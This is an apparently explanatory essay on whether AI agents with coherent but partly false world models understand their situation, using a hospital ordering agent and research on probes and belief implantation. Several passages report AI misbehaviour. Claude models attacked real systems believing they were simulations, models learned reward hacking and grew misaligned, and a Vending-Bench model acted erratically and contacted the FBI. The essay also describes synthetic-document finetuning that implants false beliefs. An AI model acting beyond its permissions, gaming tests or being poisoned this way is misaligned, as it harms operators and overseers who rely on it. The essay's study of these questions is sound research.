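# Whether AI systems with coherent but partly false world models understand their situation

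## What it means to ask whether an AI system understands its situation

An AI agent is a program, today usually built around a large language model, that carries out a task by taking actions such as sending messages, changing records and placing orders. Its choices depend on some picture of where it is and what its actions do. That picture can be coherent and still be wrong in places. Whether a system with such a picture understands its situation is partly a question about machines and partly a question in epistemology, the branch of philosophy that studies knowledge and related states. Philosophers disagree about how much error is compatible with understanding.

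Suppose an AI agent reorders medicines for a hospital. Each morning it reads the stock levels on the wards, estimates how fast each medicine is running down, and places orders with a supplier through the hospital's ordering database. This example is mostly realistic. Gibson (2026), in *AI could make hospital inventory counting obsolete*, reported that the consultancy Gartner advised hospitals to prepare for supply rooms where AI tracks stock and triggers replenishment. Mistakes in this work can also affect clinicians. An executive at the device maker BD told Buntz (2026), in *Inside BD's plan to forecast hospital drug demand with AI*, that when a hospital overcorrects for waste, clinicians go to a cabinet and cannot find the drug.

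Three versions of the agent each make one mistake. The old-address agent places the supplier's head office in a city that the supplier has left. The two-day agent plans as though every delivery took exactly two days. Deliveries actually take one to four days, and the agent's own notes describe the two-day figure as a planning simplification. The test-copy agent treats the ordering database as a test copy, where orders have no effect, but the database is live and every order brings a delivery and a bill.

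Most people would immediately forgive the error about the old address and be alarmed by the one about the test copy. Explaining why is harder, since each agent starts from a single error and all three have coherent world models.

Something similar happened in *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), which had language models run a simulated vending machine, ordering stock by e-mail and receiving it days later. In one short run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a strong model of its time, wrongly assumed its orders had arrived, so its instructions to fill the machine failed. It also thought the business would fail after ten days without sales, when the real condition was ten consecutive days without paying the two-dollar daily fee. It searched for a support team that did not exist and declared the business closed. When it was still charged the fee, it tried to contact the FBI. Current models are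 far more capable, and one run is little evidence of how often this happens. Still, most of the steps make some sense given the earlier ones.

### World models, commitments and coherence

A world model is a structure inside a system that represents entities, relations and processes in the system's surroundings and helps produce its behaviour. Engineers tend to stress prediction. *World Models* (2026), a survey, describes an internal model of how an environment changes, including how it responds to the agent's actions, and adds that the model need not reproduce every detail of the world. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) gives the example of a robot vacuum cleaner. Its camera views a living room, the network reduces the view to the robot's position on a floor plan, and that position is enough to determine how the motors move.

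Cognitive scientists often use a stricter definition. Yildirim and Paul (2023), in *From task structures to world models*, define world models as causal abstractions of real entities and processes that preserve their structure. Read strictly, this nearly rules out false world models, because a model that gets the structure wrong has not preserved it. The broader definition avoids this problem. A floor plan with a door in the wrong place is still a floor plan, and the robot will steer by it. Whether today's AI systems contain such structures is a separate question for experiments on their internal representations.

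A commitment is something that a system's world model represents as true, as the system's inferences and actions show. This report uses "commitment" instead of "belief" because, as Chen, Grimm and colleagues note in *Machine understanding* (2026), it is controversial whether current AI systems have beliefs. The word is also used in the philosophy of understanding. According to *Explicating objectual understanding*, understanding something by means of a theory requires sufficient commitment to that theory.

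The test-copy agent can take the database to be a copy without ever writing that it is one. It only has to place large trial orders freely and expect nothing to arrive. What a system writes about itself is weaker evidence than how it acts. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, acknowledged this in 2026, after Claude models had attacked real computer systems during tests that their prompts described as simulations. The company regretted having made strong claims about what Claude believed based on Claude's words alone.

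A system's actions can also leave its commitments unclear. *AutoVend* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) put language models in charge of 20 simulated vending machines that shared a warehouse. In one run, the model Kimi K3 saw that the warehouse held 4,701 units in all and tried to send out 49 batches of particular products. The simulator refused every batch because those products were short. Kimi K3's requests plainly show a false commitment about how much of those products was available. In another run, GLM-5.3-Flash asked for four units of a product at a time when only three were left, corrected itself after the refusal, and made the same impossible requests five days later. This behaviour fits both a false commitment held throughout and a true one that the model gained and then lost.

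The deployment context is the actual situation a system works in: what its actions affect, who is involved, what is permitted, and whether it is a test. For the hospital agent, this includes the wards, the supplier, the pharmacist responsible for the orders, and the fact that the database is live. A test copy and a live database may hold the same records but differ in where the orders go.

Coherence is the degree to which commitments are consistent with and support one another. The test-copy agent can do very well on this measure. The database is a copy, so orders reach nobody, so a duplicate order does no harm. Each of these fits the others, and all of them are false. (Counting errors is therefore a poor way to compare the three agents, since one mistake about the database brings a whole family of further mistakes with it.)

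The two-day agent is no less coherent than the others, even though it works with both "exactly two days" and "one to four days", because its notes label the first figure a simplification. Suppose a ward uses 30 vials a day and the agent reorders when 60 are left. If the delivery takes four days, the ward has no vials for two of them. An agent that treats the two days as a simplification can hold another 60 vials in reserve, but an agent that takes the figure as fact has no reason to. In *Scientific understanding as dependency-grasping*, Linnemann and Michels (2026) make the related point that scientific understanding often involves being aware of what one can't learn from one's models.

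### Three kinds of understanding

People use "understand" for several states. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding in Epistemology* distinguishes three, partly following the philosopher Jonathan Kvanvig. The first is understanding that something is so, as when the agent understands that insulin is running low. The second is understanding why something is so, as when it understands that insulin is running low because a ward admitted more diabetic patients. The third is understanding a subject matter or situation as a whole, as in "she understands politics" or "he understands the hospital". Philosophers call this objectual understanding because an object follows the verb. The philosopher Stephen Grimm suggests that this object is something like a system or structure whose parts depend on one another.

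The parts of a deployment context depend on one another. Stock depends on deliveries, deliveries depend on orders, and orders have an effect only if the database is live. The test-copy agent can be right about the low insulin, its cause and hundreds of similar matters while misjudging what it is doing to the hospital. A list of its separate successes would not reveal the problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021) contrasts understanding with knowledge in a similar way. A person can know that it is raining while knowing very little else, whereas the things people try to understand have connected parts. The entry also reports Grimm's view that grasping a structure means being able to anticipate how a change in one part will or will not alter the others.

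Dellsén's *Beyond Explanation* turns this into a definition. Someone understands a phenomenon when they grasp a sufficiently accurate and comprehensive model of the dependence relations in which it stands, and their understanding improves as the model becomes more accurate and comprehensive. This gives a first reason to treat the three agents differently, because nothing on the wards depends on the city of the supplier's head office, while almost everything the agent does depends on whether the database is live. But the definition depends heavily on what counts as "sufficiently" accurate and comprehensive, and philosophers disagree about whether understanding is factive, that is, whether it requires truth as knowledge does.

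### A system, a target and an account of understanding

Chen and colleagues, who come from philosophy, psychology and computer science, offer a way to make claims about understanding precise without defending one theory of it. Every such claim has the form "S understands T", where S is a system and T is a target, and much confusion comes from leaving one or both vague.

They distinguish four levels at which one can specify S. A base system is a general type, such as language models as a class. A trained system is one particular model after training. An embedded system is a trained model together with the tools, data and instructions it uses while working. A distributed system is a larger unit, which may include people. The hospital agent is an embedded system, which matters because the language model inside it has no commitment about this particular database until someone gives it instructions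 and access. If a pharmacist reviews each order, the agent and pharmacist together may understand that the database is live even though the agent does not.

T needs the same care. The test-copy agent may correctly say that sending an order twice through a live database would bring two consignments. If so, it understands something about ordering systems but is wrong about which kind it is using. It lacks what *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) calls "state-of-the-world understanding", a grasp of contingent facts that is updated as they change. The paper distinguishes this from having concepts and from finding the compact principle behind many facts.

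Chen and colleagues describe two core accounts of understanding. On a model-based account, understanding consists in having the right internal structure, such as a world model that represents how delivery depends on ordering. The obvious worry is that a system might have this structure but not use it. People would hesitate to say that someone understands Newton's law of gravitation if that person kept misapplying it, even if a brain scan found the law encoded. On an ability-based account, understanding consists in what the system can do, such as predict, solve problems or say what would have happened had things been different. But it is hard to infer a general ability from a finite set of observed successes, especially when developers have optimized the system for the test it passes.

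Either account can include further requirements. One is a causal history in which the model or ability came about through the right connection to the target. Chen and colleagues imagine an AI therapist that has learned about a patient called Alex. If it had instead learned about a second Alex, whom it has never met, its internal state would be exactly the same, yet people may want to say that it understands only the first. Similarly, the records in the hospital case do not distinguish a live database from an identical copy, so the agent's commitment is about the live one because its commands run there.

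The other optional requirement is experience. It is most appealing as a requirement for understanding people, since plausibly nobody fully understands grief without some feeling of what it is like. There is no accepted way to measure experience in machines or in anything else, and it is hard to see why reordering medicines would require it.

A given finding may constitute understanding or only be evidence of it, depending on the account one chooses. A high test score may be part of understanding on an ability-based account, but on a model-based account it is at best indirect evidence of an internal model.

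### The look-up table and the equation

Chen and colleagues show how much this matters with two imaginary programs that predict how far an object falls in a given time. LOOK-UP holds a table of observed distances for a finite set of times and returns the matching entry. EQUATION computes

d = ½ g t²

where d is the distance, t the time and g the acceleration due to gravity, about 9.8 metres per second squared. For a fall of two seconds it gives 19.6 metres. The formula leaves out air resistance, so it is an idealization, a deliberate departure from the truth that makes a model easier to use or more revealing. Air slows real objects, and so EQUATION can miss where the table, with its actual observations, is right. On a certain test LOOK-UP answers 83% of the inputs correctly and EQUATION 76%.

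Two imaginary researchers, Dr Benchmark and Dr Decode, agree on every fact about the programs but disagree about which one understands falling objects better. Dr Benchmark, who counts a program's score as at least part of understanding, picks LOOK-UP, while Dr Decode, who looks inside the programs, picks EQUATION.

A model-based account explains Dr Decode's choice. EQUATION explicitly represents distance as growing with the square of time, while LOOK-UP has only separate pairs of numbers. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (Freeborn, 2026) supports a similar verdict. On Freeborn's account, a system understands a property of a target when it has an adequate internal model that tracks real regularities, connects to the target through stable "bridge principles", and supports reliable prediction. A system that merely memorizes has not compressed any regularity, so it lacks this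 kind of understanding.

An ability-based account can also favour EQUATION if the tests include times missing from the table. For 2.5 seconds, for example, EQUATION returns about 30.6 metres and LOOK-UP fails. The original ranking therefore depended heavily on the choice of questions, and a test using only new times would have reversed it. Causal history gives a less clear answer. If the table records real measurements, LOOK-UP has a direct connection to actual falling objects, including the effects of air, though perhaps only enough for a narrow understanding of those cases. The requirement of experience does not distinguish between the programs.

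The example shows that a false commitment does not by itself rule out understanding in the hospital agent, and that a better score does not establish it. EQUATION falsely treats the air as absent, yet one may still reasonably credit it with more understanding than its rival. The example does not show that every falsehood is as harmless as the missing air. On Freeborn's account, the test-copy agent looks worse off than EQUATION, because its model of ordering may track real regularities well and yet be tied to the wrong thing.

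### Understanding, reliability and trust

The case of the hospital agent raises three questions. Does a system with a coherent but partly false world model understand its deployment context? If so, does that understanding make its actions reliable? And does that understanding give the people around the system reason to trust it?

An answer to one of these questions does not carry over to the next. LOOK-UP is the more reliable program for anyone who asks only about times in its table. In a less artificial case, Shi and colleagues compared five language models with a fixed set of inventory rules over 180 simulated days. The rules finished with about 211,000 yuan in net assets. Only GPT-6.1 Sol did better, with about 309,000, and the other four averaged between roughly 92,000 and 148,000. Few people would say that the rules understand retail better than those four models, although a strict ability-based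 account tends to support that conclusion.

Deciding whether to trust an AI system is also difficult because people carry over habits from judging one another. A high mark in the bar exam is decent evidence that a law graduate understands the law, since in humans it tends to go with relevant knowledge, experience and ability. Chen and colleagues point out that GPT-4 could already score within the top 10% on that exam without any experience of legal practice, and perhaps without the ability to generalize that the exam detects in people. They warn that trust based on such an inference can be misguided. A pharmacist deciding whether to let the agent order unsupervised faces the same problem. She could infer less from the agent's correct answers about stock levels than from a human colleague's, because a colleague would be very unlikely to mistake the hospital's live ordering system for a copy.

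## Whether AI systems have world models that can be true or false

The three hospital agents differ in what they take to be true. If AI systems take nothing to be true, the test-copy agent has made no mistake about the database and has only produced outputs that people read as mistaken. Two well-known arguments support the view that AI systems take nothing to be true, one about computers in general and one about language models.

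### The Chinese Room and the octopus

The philosopher John Searle presented the Chinese Room argument in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980). He imagined himself locked in a room with a stock of Chinese characters and a rulebook in English. People outside pass in strings of characters. Searle, who knows no Chinese, matches the shapes against the rulebook and passes back the strings it prescribes. The people outside take his answers for a native speaker's, yet he understands none of them. Searle argued that a computer running these rules as a program would have nothing he lacks, so running a program is not enough for understanding. In his view, the rules deal only with the shapes of symbols, which do not determine their meaning.

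Many critics replied that Searle is only one part of a system, and that the man, the rulebook and the notes together may understand Chinese even though the man does not. Searle answered that he could memorize the rulebook, work entirely in his head, and still not know what the characters mean. This does not settle the matter, because it is not obvious that his English-speaking self is the authority on what the rest of him takes to be true. The memorized program would let him discuss hamburgers fluently in Chinese, yet he would be unable to say in English what the conversation was about. In Chen and colleagues' terms, the two sides disagree about S.

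Another reply puts the computer inside a robot with cameras and limbs. Searle objected that a camera would only deliver more symbols, and that the reply concedes his main point by adding contact with the world to the program. The concession is harmless in the hospital case because the agent has such contact. It reads a count, sends an order, and a van arrives, so nobody has to claim that its program alone gives it commitments about insulin.

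Searle thought that understanding depends on causal powers of the brain that a simulation need not share. A commitment requires less than understanding, because it shows in what a system infers and does, and a system could have one without any awareness of what its symbols mean. The Chinese Room may therefore be a sound argument about conscious comprehension even if the test-copy agent has a false commitment.

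In *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), the computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argue that a language model trained only on text cannot learn meaning, which they define as a relation between linguistic expressions and the communicative intents behind them. Those intents usually concern things outside language, and the training text contains only the expressions.

They illustrate this with an octopus. Two people, stranded on separate islands, send each other messages through an undersea cable. An octopus taps the cable, becomes very good at predicting replies, and eventually cuts the cable and poses as one of the two. It handles small talk well. But when the other islander reports an angry bear and asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks, the octopus can't help, because it has never come across a bear or a stick.

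Current language models handle requests of this kind easily. That counts against the octopus argument as a forecast, although Bender and Koller could answer that a model with enough survival advice in its training data need not know what any of it is about. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, instead challenge the sceptic's inference from what training rewarded to how the system works. A system trained only to predict text may still track the truth as a means of predicting it, just as humans came to track the truth in some domains although natural selection favoured reproduction. Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, likewise argue that inferring a lack of cognition from a simple objective rests on misconceptions about optimization.

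A narrower worry remains, that a model's words are not about anything. Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen answer it with the externalist argument that a word's reference depends partly on the speaker's links to a community. Someone who cannot tell an elm from a beech still refers to elms with the word "elm", because other speakers fixed its use. Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill instead locate meaning in the roles that concepts play relative to one another inside the system. The sceptic has to defeat both arguments and also account for systems trained on images and on the results of their own actions, since Bender and Koller's argument concerns training on form alone.

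### What makes an inner state a commitment

These replies make it possible that AI systems have commitments, but they don't show that any system does. In 2023 the philosopher Jacqueline Harding proposed three tests for whether a pattern of activity inside a language model represents something. As Herrmann and Levinstein summarize them, the pattern must carry information about the thing, the model must use the pattern in the right way for its task, and the pattern must be able to misrepresent the thing.

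Suppose some internal state of the hospital agent is on when the agent treats a database as a test copy. The state carries information if, across many databases, it tends to be on for test copies and off for live ones. The agent uses the state if switching it off makes the agent place orders more carefully. The state can misrepresent if it can be on while the database is live.

The most important test here is whether a state can misrepresent, and this is also the hardest test to justify. If a state activates for copies and also for some live databases, one could say that it represents "databases that look like copies" and has never been wrong. Calling it wrong requires some basis for saying what it is supposed to track. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* discusses a proposal by Mollo and Millière, who argue that training provides this basis. Training keeps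 internal states because of what they contribute, much as natural selection keeps hearts because they pump blood. On this view, a state whose function is to track copies is in error when a live database activates it.

In 2024, researchers at Anthropic found a pattern in Claude 3 Sonnet that responded to the Golden Gate Bridge across languages and in pictures, with its strongest responses only to that bridge. The model had previously said that it had no physical form. When the researchers set the pattern to ten times its normal maximum and asked about its physical form, the model answered that it was the bridge. Because the researchers caused this error, it is little evidence of how often such errors arise in normal use, but it shows that the pattern drives the model's behaviour and that the model can apply it to the wrong thing.

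Herrmann and Levinstein require more, because they want to identify beliefs and not just representations of bridges. They look for a representation of truth, meaning that the model internally marks sentences as true or false and uses those marks. Researchers usually look for this with a probe, a small separate program that takes the numbers inside the model as the model processes a sentence and classifies the sentence as true or false. Herrmann and Levinstein set four conditions, each of which a representation can meet to varying degrees.

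Accuracy requires a probe's verdicts to be mostly right on questions where we would expect the model to have true beliefs, but accuracy alone is not enough. Azaria and Mitchell's probes scored above 80% on common facts. When Herrmann and Levinstein added negated sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy fell to between 40% and 60%, so the probes had picked up something other than truth.

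Coherence requires logical consistency and stable answers when the wording changes. A model's verdict on "Paris is in France and Proust was French" should not depend on the order of the two halves. Many properties other than truth also pass this test, such as being what most Westerners believe. Uniformity requires the same internal marking to work for cities, numbers and job candidates. Use requires the model to rely on the marking when it produces its output. There is evidence of use if the model recommends a newspaper for keeping off the rain after researchers push its internal state for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards false.

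Mendozza and Søgaard (2026), in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, applied all four conditions to language models. In large models they found strong accuracy, and changing activity along the direction their probes had identified reliably changed behaviour. Training the probes on varied data gave directions that held across domains. Coherence was only moderate, so the test-copy agent's internal commitments may be less coherent than they appear from its output.

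### Does requiring accuracy rule out widespread error?

If a representation counts as a belief only when it is mostly true, as the accuracy condition requires, then a system with widespread false beliefs seems impossible by definition. This is a worry because the definition would partly settle how much a system can get wrong and still understand its situation.

Herrmann and Levinstein avoid this by applying their accuracy condition only to some subjects. They compare the condition to the principle of charity, which the philosopher Donald Davidson used to explain how someone could interpret a speaker of an unknown language. The interpreter starts with simple matters, such as whether it is raining or there is a chair in the room, and assumes that the speaker is mostly right about them. Once the interpreter has used these to work out what the speaker's words mean, they can discover that the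 speaker is wrong about monetary policy. Similarly, researchers can calibrate a probe on settled facts and then use it to look for systematic falsehoods elsewhere.

Uniformity is important here, meaning that the same internal state must mark both "Paris is in France" and "this database is a test copy" as true. Otherwise, nobody could distinguish a false commitment about the database from an internal state that means nothing. A model that meets this requirement can be right about geography and wrong about almost everything in its deployment context.

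The condition still rules out beliefs in a system whose internal marks are wrong everywhere. Herrmann and Levinstein accept this largely on practical grounds, since marks that are wrong and make no difference to performance do not help explain the system. They allow that a model trained on specially curated falsehoods might call for a different condition, such as having beliefs that are reasonable given what it has read. This exception is probably needed, because a human victim of a perfect deception seems to have beliefs. The exception does not affect the hospital agents, which are right about most things.

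### A board game and the planets

The best-known early evidence for world models in networks built like language models came from Othello, a game in which players place discs on an eight-by-eight board and flip the opposing discs they trap. In *Emergent World Representations* (2023), Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network on lists of moves without giving it the board or the rules. After training on 20 million synthetic games, it proposed an illegal move about 0.01% of the time. Memory alone does not explain this, because a network trained without any games that began with one of the four possible opening moves still erred on only about 0.02% of the moves in such games.

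Li and colleagues then trained probes to read the state of each square from the network's internal activity. The probes were wrong about 1.7% of the time, compared with 26.2% for probes on a network with random weights. Next they altered the activity so that the probes read a disc as the opposite colour. The network then proposed moves that were legal on the altered board, even for boards that no real game could reach. This comes close to demonstrating all three of Harding's tests, because the internal board carries information, it drives the moves, and the network still acts on it when the intervention has made it false.

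Simple linear probes had failed on this network, with error rates above 20%. Neel Nanda and colleagues soon found that they failed because they were trained to detect "black" and "white", while the network encoded "mine" and "yours", which switch with each turn. Linear probes worked very well once the researchers used those categories. A failed search for a commitment may only mean that the researchers used the wrong categories.

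Adam Karvonen reported a similar internal board in a network trained on chess games. But according to Gupta and Pruthi's *Beyond World Models* (2026), some research suggests that these internal models are collections of learned heuristics instead of clean, human-like mental models. One heuristic might update a few particular squares after a particular kind of move. Such a collection can still be a world model in the broad sense, just as a floor plan pieced together from rough measurements can still be used to steer a robot. But it makes local errors more likely, because one heuristic can fail while the others work.

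*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* treats this mixture as typical of language models. It describes three tiers of understanding, each with its own kind of internal organization. Concepts correspond to features, such as the one for the Golden Gate Bridge, facts about the world correspond to links between features, and principles correspond to compact mechanisms. Evidence for these compact mechanisms includes "grokking", in which a network apparently just memorizes examples for a long stretch of training, then abruptly starts to answer new ones correctly. The network's internal complexity usually falls at the same time.

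The higher tiers do not replace the lower ones. Language models also store fragments of their training text word for word and exploit shallow correlations, and several mechanisms can work on a task in parallel. We therefore have to ask which mechanism produced a given answer, and there is little point in asking whether language models as a class have world models. For example, the hospital agent could estimate insulin use from a proper model of how wards consume it, but treat the database as a copy just because its name contains the word "test".

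Good predictions do not reveal which mechanism is at work, as Keyon Vafa and colleagues showed in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025). They trained a network on simulated orbits from ten million solar systems. It predicted the planets' positions almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.9999, where 1 would be a perfect fit. In a real solar system, Newton's law determines these paths:

F = G m₁m₂ / r²

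Here F is the force between two bodies, m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. Doubling the distance cuts the force to a quarter.

To test whether the network relied on anything like this law, the researchers trained it a little further, this time to predict forces, and searched for the formula that best described its answers. The formulas were nothing like Newton's, and they changed depending on which solar systems the researchers tested. The search method could find the law, since it did so for a comparison predictor that had access to each system's true state. The same group had earlier found a comparable gap in a network trained on taxi routes.

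This method also gave a different result for Othello. When Vafa and colleagues further trained networks to reconstruct the board, the networks often produced a wrong board with exactly the same legal next moves as the real one. This is compatible with the earlier probes, which showed that information about the board was present. A network can contain that information and still rely on a coarser grouping of boards by their legal next moves when it learns something new, because its original training rewarded only legal moves.

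The result doesn't show that the orbit network has no world model. The network may well have commitments about positions and speeds but none about forces, much as Kepler described the planets' paths accurately decades before Newton explained them with a force. The result also doesn't show what current large models can do, since Newton's law appears many times in their training data. It does weaken the inference from accurate prediction to any particular commitment. Even if the agent forecast stock correctly for a year, for example, the pharmacist would learn very little about what the agent takes the database to be.

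### Implanting false facts

The most direct way to test whether a language model can hold a false commitment is to give it one and see how far it spreads. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) did this with 24 false claims, mainly in Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta. One claim was that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F, although the usual temperature is 350°F.

The researchers' main technique is synthetic document finetuning. They wrote a detailed description of a world in which the claim is true, and a language model turned it into 40,000 documents, such as news articles, textbook passages and academic papers. They then trained Llama on these documents together with 40,000 ordinary web pages. For comparison, they stated the claim as persuasively as they could in the model's standing instructions, or edited the model's weights directly with a method that targets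 individual facts.

They measured the depth of the resulting belief in three ways. To test generality, they gave the model tasks that depended on the claim without mentioning it, such as writing code for a smart oven or estimating a bakery's maintenance budget. To test robustness, they told the model that its training had included something false and that it should reason from first principles, asked it to find the error in a text containing the claim, and had a second model argue against it over four turns. They also used probes to compare the model's internal representation of the claim with its representations of ordinary truths.

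Directly editing the weights worked poorly throughout. Models given persuasive instructions passed the generality tests, using the false baking temperature in their code and estimates, but they often abandoned the claim under pressure. Models trained on the documents also passed the generality tests and did much better under pressure, keeping most of the false claims through the debate and sometimes trying to persuade their opponent. In a separate test, letting the reasoning model Qwen3-32B think for longer made almost no difference. In one case it mentioned the common advice to bake at 350°F but still chose 450°F.

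The contrast between instructions and documents is the most useful result here because it gives some way to tell whether a model is committed to a claim or only pretending. When the researchers told a model outright to pretend that a claim was true, it also did well on simple questions and badly once they asked it to scrutinize its reasoning. A model can therefore act on a claim, even in unfamiliar tasks, without being committed to it.

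How well an implanted claim took hold depended strongly on how plausible it was to the model beforehand. The researchers also trained a more demanding probe to look for any internal difference between implanted falsehoods and truths in a smaller Llama model with 20 implanted false claims. The table shows the results for claims implanted through documents.

| Kind of false claim | Example | Survived challenge | Escaped the demanding probe |
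|---|---|---|---|
| Event after the model's training data end | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | Mostly | All |
| Event before they end | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 | Mostly | Three of five |
| Subtle technical falsehood | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane | Mostly | None |
| Blatant falsehood | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Some did not | None |

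Synthetic documents contain more words that express surprise than ordinary web pages do, and the probe may have relied on such traces. The model therefore does not necessarily disbelieve a claim that the probe flagged.

The most interesting failure is the gravity claim, an inverse cube law under which doubling the distance would cut the force to an eighth. The trained model used this law to solve physics problems, and its beliefs about gravity even affected its estimates of the chance of finding planets around other stars. Yet when the researchers asked it to criticize a text that stated the law, it correctly identified the law as false. By Herrmann and Levinstein's standard, this is a weak belief at best, because it fails on coherence. It is probably better to say that the model is committed to the inverse cube law in some kinds of task and to Newton's law in others. A world model can therefore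 be false in some tasks but not others, and a single question will not show this.

The pattern in the table suggests that an agent could easily acquire false beliefs about its deployment. Training gives most models a lot of information that contradicts an inverse cube law, but none about whether a particular hospital's database is live. A false claim about a deployment context therefore resembles the one about Indonesia, which is the kind that took hold most easily. The analogy is imperfect, because an agent would normally pick up its error from instructions or from clues it encounters during the task, not from 40,000 documents.

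Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, come closer to that situation. They trained Qwen3-8B, a small model, on documents about thousands of false facts, with each document preceded by its fact in a marked slot. They then put new false facts in the slot and measured how often the model's answers acted on the fact without mentioning where it came from. On simple questions, the rate rose from 0.09 for the original model to 0.65 after training on 100 facts and 0.86 after 10,000. A tool for reading words off the model's internal activity found terms such as "false" and "wrong" when the original model processed a false fact, but rarely found them in the trained model. These beliefs withstood user pushback less well than those from ordinary document training.

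Sutradhar and Roger also tested facts about the model's own situation, but measured only behaviour. They decline to call the result belief, because a model that acts on such a fact may be going along with what it was told. The strongest experimental evidence for false commitments therefore concerns cakes, golfers and concrete, and the evidence is weaker for commitments about whether a system is live.

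Tests of belief depth have limits. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) trained Llama 3.3 70B on about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking as acceptable. Reward hacking means exploiting flaws in a test to score well without doing the task, and models that learn it can become broadly misaligned. Telling a model during training that the hacking is acceptable largely prevents this misalignment, so a model that already believed it was acceptable should have been protected. The trained model passed the tests of belief, including debate and indirect questions. It then learned to reward hack on coding problems and became more misaligned than models not trained on the documents, with misalignment scores of 0.37 to 0.55 across training runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36.

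In a further experiment, documents linking reward hacking to particular ethical views did steer later learning as intended. Jose and Stastny conclude that document training can add a new association but does not easily override an old one. The belief they tried to implant was partly a value judgement, which may behave differently from a factual belief about, say, a baking temperature. Even so, their result suggests measuring how a supposed belief affects what the model learns next, as well as the belief's generality, robustness and internal representation.

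### Dominoes and the number 641

Gupta and Pruthi grant that AI systems may have world models but argue that having one would not be enough for understanding. They define a world model as an internal representation that tracks objects, their states, and the rules by which the states change. They use three cases from the philosophy of science and mathematics. A person can check every step of a proof without understanding why the steps come in that order, or picture the electrons jumping between orbits in Bohr's atom without knowing that Bohr proposed the jumps to explain the sharp lines in the light that atoms emit. The third case is a computer made of dominoes, which they take from Douglas Hofstadter.

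The machine is made of dominoes that pop back up after falling, so signals can run along them, split, join and loop. Someone sets up 641 dominoes in an input row and tips the first, and the machine tests whether 641 has a divisor other than 1 and itself. If it finds one, a signal runs down one stretch of dominoes, the divisor stretch. If it finds none, a signal runs down another. Someone using a model that tracks dominoes can explain why a certain domino in the divisor stretch never falls by saying that its neighbours never fell, and can repeat this explanation all the way back to the start. The better explanation is that 641 is prime, a fact that isn't in any list of standing and fallen dominoes.

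Changing the machine tests this. Adding a domino to the input makes the number 642, which is even, so a signal runs down the divisor stretch. A perfect domino tracker predicts this as well as a person who knows about primes, though with far more work. If someone rebuilds the machine with a different layout, or out of marbles, the person who knows about primes can say immediately what 641 will produce, while the tracker has to start again. So far Gupta and Pruthi seem right, and the two differ in ability, not only in how satisfying their explanations feel. But if someone glues down a domino in the middle of the prime stretch, the tracker predicts that the signal will stop there, and the person who knows only about primes gets it wrong. In Chen and colleagues' terms, they have different targets, since the tracker understands the device and the other person understands the computation. A full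 understanding of the machine requires both.

A defender of world models can also reply that "641 is prime" could be one of the states in the model. Gupta and Pruthi anticipate this reply and answer that it would make the framework less explanatory and harder to refute, since one could always add whatever concept a critic found missing. This is a fair complaint about adding concepts after the fact, but it has less force if each addition has to pass Harding's tests. Researchers would have to find an internal state that carries information about primality, show that changing it changes the system's predictions, and show that it can be wrong, and they could fail at any of these steps.

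The hospital agent could lack a concept in the same way. It could represent every row of the ordering database correctly and predict how each entry will change when it places an order. But the rows need not record whether the database is live, which is the fact that explains why a van arrives. An agent that tracked only the rows would not take the database to be either live or a copy, so it could not be wrong about which it is. The test-copy agent is wrong about this if it places large trial orders because it takes the database to be a copy. Its world model is then false, but also richer than that of an agent that tracks only the rows.

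## Whether a coherent picture is enough for understanding

The test-copy agent's commitments are false but coherent, and some philosophers think coherence is most of what understanding involves. Kvanvig, in a passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, holds that to understand a subject is to grasp the explanatory and conceptual connections between pieces of information about it. The philosopher Wayne Riggs takes a similar view. On this view, a student who has only memorized facts from a textbook would not gain understanding by learning one more, because the student doesn't grasp how the facts are related.

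Kvanvig also requires the central beliefs to be true. Linda Zagzebski gives coherence more weight, tying understanding to internal consistency and to transparency, meaning that people who understand something are directly aware of what they understand. Grimm (2006), in *Is Understanding A Species Of Knowledge?*, quotes her as writing that "it is impossible to understand without understanding that one understands". As he reconstructs her reasoning, understanding consists in seeing how pieces of information connect, and one can only "see" a connection that is open to the mind's view. On her account, at least some understanding requires no true beliefs. If she is right, the test-copy agent might understand its situation.

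### Defining coherence

Laurence BonJour, who defended the theory that coherence is what justifies beliefs, gave five conditions in 1985. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification*, by Erik Olsson, lists them:

- A coherent system of beliefs must be logically consistent.
- It is more coherent the more it is probabilistically consistent, so holding a belief while also thinking it very improbable counts against it.
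- More and stronger inferential connections between beliefs make it more coherent.
- It is less coherent if it divides into subsystems with few connections between them.
- Unexplained anomalies make it less coherent.

The test-copy agent does well on all five conditions until it receives an invoice it can't explain. But BonJour does not say how to weigh the conditions when one system has more connections and another has fewer anomalies. The third condition also favours large systems just because they have room for more connections, so Olsson suggests dividing the number of connections by the number of beliefs.

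Other philosophers have tried to define coherence by a single number. Tomoji Shogenji's measure, from 1999, divides the probability that all the claims are true by the product of their separate probabilities. For two claims A and B:

C(A, B) = P(A and B) / (P(A) × P(B))

Suppose a hospital group has 100 ordering databases, of which 90 are live and 10 are test copies. Orders reach a supplier from every live database and from none of the copies. For a database picked at random, "this is a copy" and "its orders reach nobody" each have a probability of 0.1. The two claims are always true together, so the probability of both is also 0.1. Dividing this by the product of their separate probabilities gives a coherence score of 0.1 / (0.1 × 0.1) = 10. A score of 1 would mean that neither claim affects the probability of the other. *On the truth-conduciveness of coherence*, by William Roche, examines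 a set of three claims that scores exactly 1 and concludes that the set is consistent but not coherent.

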